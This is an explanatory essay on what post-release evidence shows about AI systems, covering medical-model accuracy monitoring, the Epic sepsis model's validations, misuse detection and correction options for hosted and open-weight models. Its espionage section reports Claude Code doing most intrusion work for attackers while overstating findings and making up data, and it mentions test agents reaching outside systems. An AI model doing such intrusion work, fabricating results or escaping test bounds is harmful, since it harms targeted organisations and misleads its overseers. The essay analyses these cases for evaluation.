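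The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. A clinic that misses one melanoma may attribute it to chance, but an authority with similar reports from ten clinics can look for a common cause. But the reports can't show how accurate the software is. Ten missed melanomas would be terrible among 500 patients and excellent among a million, and the reports don't include the number of patients.

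### Detecting a fall in accuracy

To measure accuracy in use, the firm needs to compare the software's answers with correct diagnoses, which it will get mainly for the moles the software flags. A doctor may remove a flagged mole and send it to a laboratory, but usually nobody examines a mole further if the software calls it harmless. The firm would therefore learn how many alarms were false but not how many melanomas the software missed. To find that out, it would have to ask doctors to check a random sample of the "harmless" moles or follow the patients for years.

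Suppose doctors check 1,000 randomly chosen photographs a month, and accuracy has so far been 95%. The monthly figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the firm investigates only when the figure falls below about 92.9%, which is three standard deviations under 95%, chance alone will seldom trigger an investigation. If true accuracy fell to 93%, a little under half of the monthly figures would fall below that threshold, so the firm would typically notice within two or three months.

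A large fall in accuracy at one clinic can have little effect on the overall figure. If a clinic that supplies 5% of the photographs buys a new camera and its accuracy drops from 95% to 75%, the overall figure falls by only one point. The firm would then investigate in about one month out of twelve. It would find the problem sooner with separate figures for each clinic, though each figure would be based on fewer photographs.

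The firm can also compare incoming photographs with those in its original tests, for example by brightness or the patient's age. This needs no diagnoses and can give a warning within days. But it shows only that the inputs have changed, and the software may still work well on the new ones.

### The 2021 validation of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and hospitals try to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

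Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a validation using their own hospital's records. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance could not explain the difference from Epic's figures.

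Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the hospital's alert level, which was within Epic's recommended range. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert is most useful when clinicians have not treated the patient with antibiotics in time, and the model flagged such a patient in just 183 of the 2,552 cases.

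Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians recognise anyway. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

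Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Both figures can be correct, but the Michigan figure is the one a hospital would need when deciding whether to buy the model. Including more patients in Epic's original tests would not have helped, because the company would have labelled them the same way.

### A shortfall is different from a decline

Later studies confirmed that the sepsis model performed worse in hospitals than Epic had reported. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside validations of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's pooled AUC was 0.65, and in one study its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Two other models, which predict readmission and the need for end-of-life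 care, also fell short of the ranges Epic had reported. Epic's model that predicts patient deterioration had an AUC of 0.79, close to the reported 0.80.

These comparisons show that the models performed worse in hospitals than in the developer's tests. They do not show that the models got worse over time, which would require measuring the same model in the same hospital by the same definition at two dates. For the sepsis model, the closest evidence is two Michigan studies in the review, published in 2021 and 2024. Their AUCs were 0.63 and 0.62, so the model seems to have been weak there from the beginning.

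Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals could adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The old version had kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients, and a change in the kind of patients could not have caused the improvement.

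Even so, when the alert threshold was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version's AUC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score but 0.62 when calculated from every prediction. The lower figure may be more informative for a clinician who has to respond to individual alerts.

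Good evidence doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

If someone causes harm with a model's help, and records show that the model did the relevant work, this refutes the claim that the model can't do that work, just as the model's success on a test would.

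In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about activity it had detected in mid-September. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Anthropic claimed that a group "highly likely" funded by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the intrusion work. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of organisations.

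If Anthropic's account is accurate, a Claude model working with the attackers' own software and under some human direction could do much of the work in real intrusions. This is stronger evidence of ability than a test score, because the targets were real organisations and nobody had simplified the task. It does not show that the model could do the same without people. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results.

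Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was. A figure of 80% to 90% for the AI's share of the work depends on what one counts, and if people made a tenth of the decisions, those may have been the difficult ones. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* objects that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Without those traces, outsiders largely had to take the company's word for what had happened. The article also considers the campaign's success limited.

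The campaign also had no control group. The attackers might have breached the same organisations with ordinary tools and more staff, so the case is evidence of what the model could do but only weak evidence of uplift.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems, which likewise showed what models could do against real defences.

### What a quiet period shows

Suppose a model has been public for a year and nobody has reported a serious misuse. The model may lack the dangerous ability, but perhaps nobody tried to use it, or someone did and nobody noticed. People who plan a serious crime have good reason to hide it, and the harm may come long after they used the model.

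The formula for a clean series of trials applies here too, with misuses in place of trials. If people misuse a model ten times and the provider has a 5% chance of detecting each misuse, it will miss all ten about 60% of the time. With a 50% detection rate, it will miss all ten about 0.1% of the time. A year with no detected misuse is therefore good evidence only if the provider can show a high detection rate. It could estimate the rate by having staff stage misuse and counting how often its monitoring detects it, much as testers use positive controls to check elicitation. Real offenders may be better at hiding than the staff, so the estimate would probably be too high.

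A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen when the event would be hard to hide. This supports METR's argument from the months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6, because many people were using the model for research, and some would have had reason to announce it if the model had automated a dangerous field. A lack of reports of covert weapons work over the same months would be much weaker evidence that none had taken place.

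Waiting longer adds little evidence if a provider's detection rate is close to zero, because each month would look nearly the same whether or not misuse was taking place. This is a particular problem for threats that nobody has thought of, since the provider doesn't know what to look for.

### New tools and retraining after release

A model's record so far is also weak evidence of what it will do with better supporting software. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of computer tasks, depending on the software around it. In the paper's own test, a very small model found all nine planted security weaknesses when it worked inside a larger system with hand-made components, but without those components it found none that the test could confirm by crashing the program. The test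 used a single artificial target, and the added components account for much of the result. Still, someone who builds such a system after release can give an existing model abilities that it never showed in earlier use.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the result may differ considerably from the model the developer tested. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can test the altered versions or limit what customers train on, but it can do neither once the model's weights (its trained parameters) are public.

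### What a provider can still see and correct

A developer that makes a model's weights public also loses most of its evidence. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see requests or answers and has no account to close. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model, the first sign of the campaign might have come from a victim.

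| Product | What the provider can observe | Corrections still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-image software in clinics | Results that clinics share | Update it, warn users, withdraw it |
| Model on the developer's servers | Requests and answers, within its privacy rules | Tighten safeguards, close accounts, suspend the model |
| Model with public weights | Published research and other people's reports | Warn users, offer a safer version, stop official downloads |

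Authorities can also intervene. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) refers to decisions to withdraw or recall an AI system from a national market. According to Riegler and colleagues, the Commission has also been able to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, if necessary, since August 2026.

A developer can suspend a hosted model quickly and restore it later. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers to comply. The suspension was disruptive, but the government lifted the directive on 30 June after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

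Nobody can recall every copy of a model with public weights. A safer version helps people who choose to install it, but someone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. The same is true of a private model once its weights are stolen. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. A report can give likely victims time to strengthen their defences, though it can't bring the weights back.
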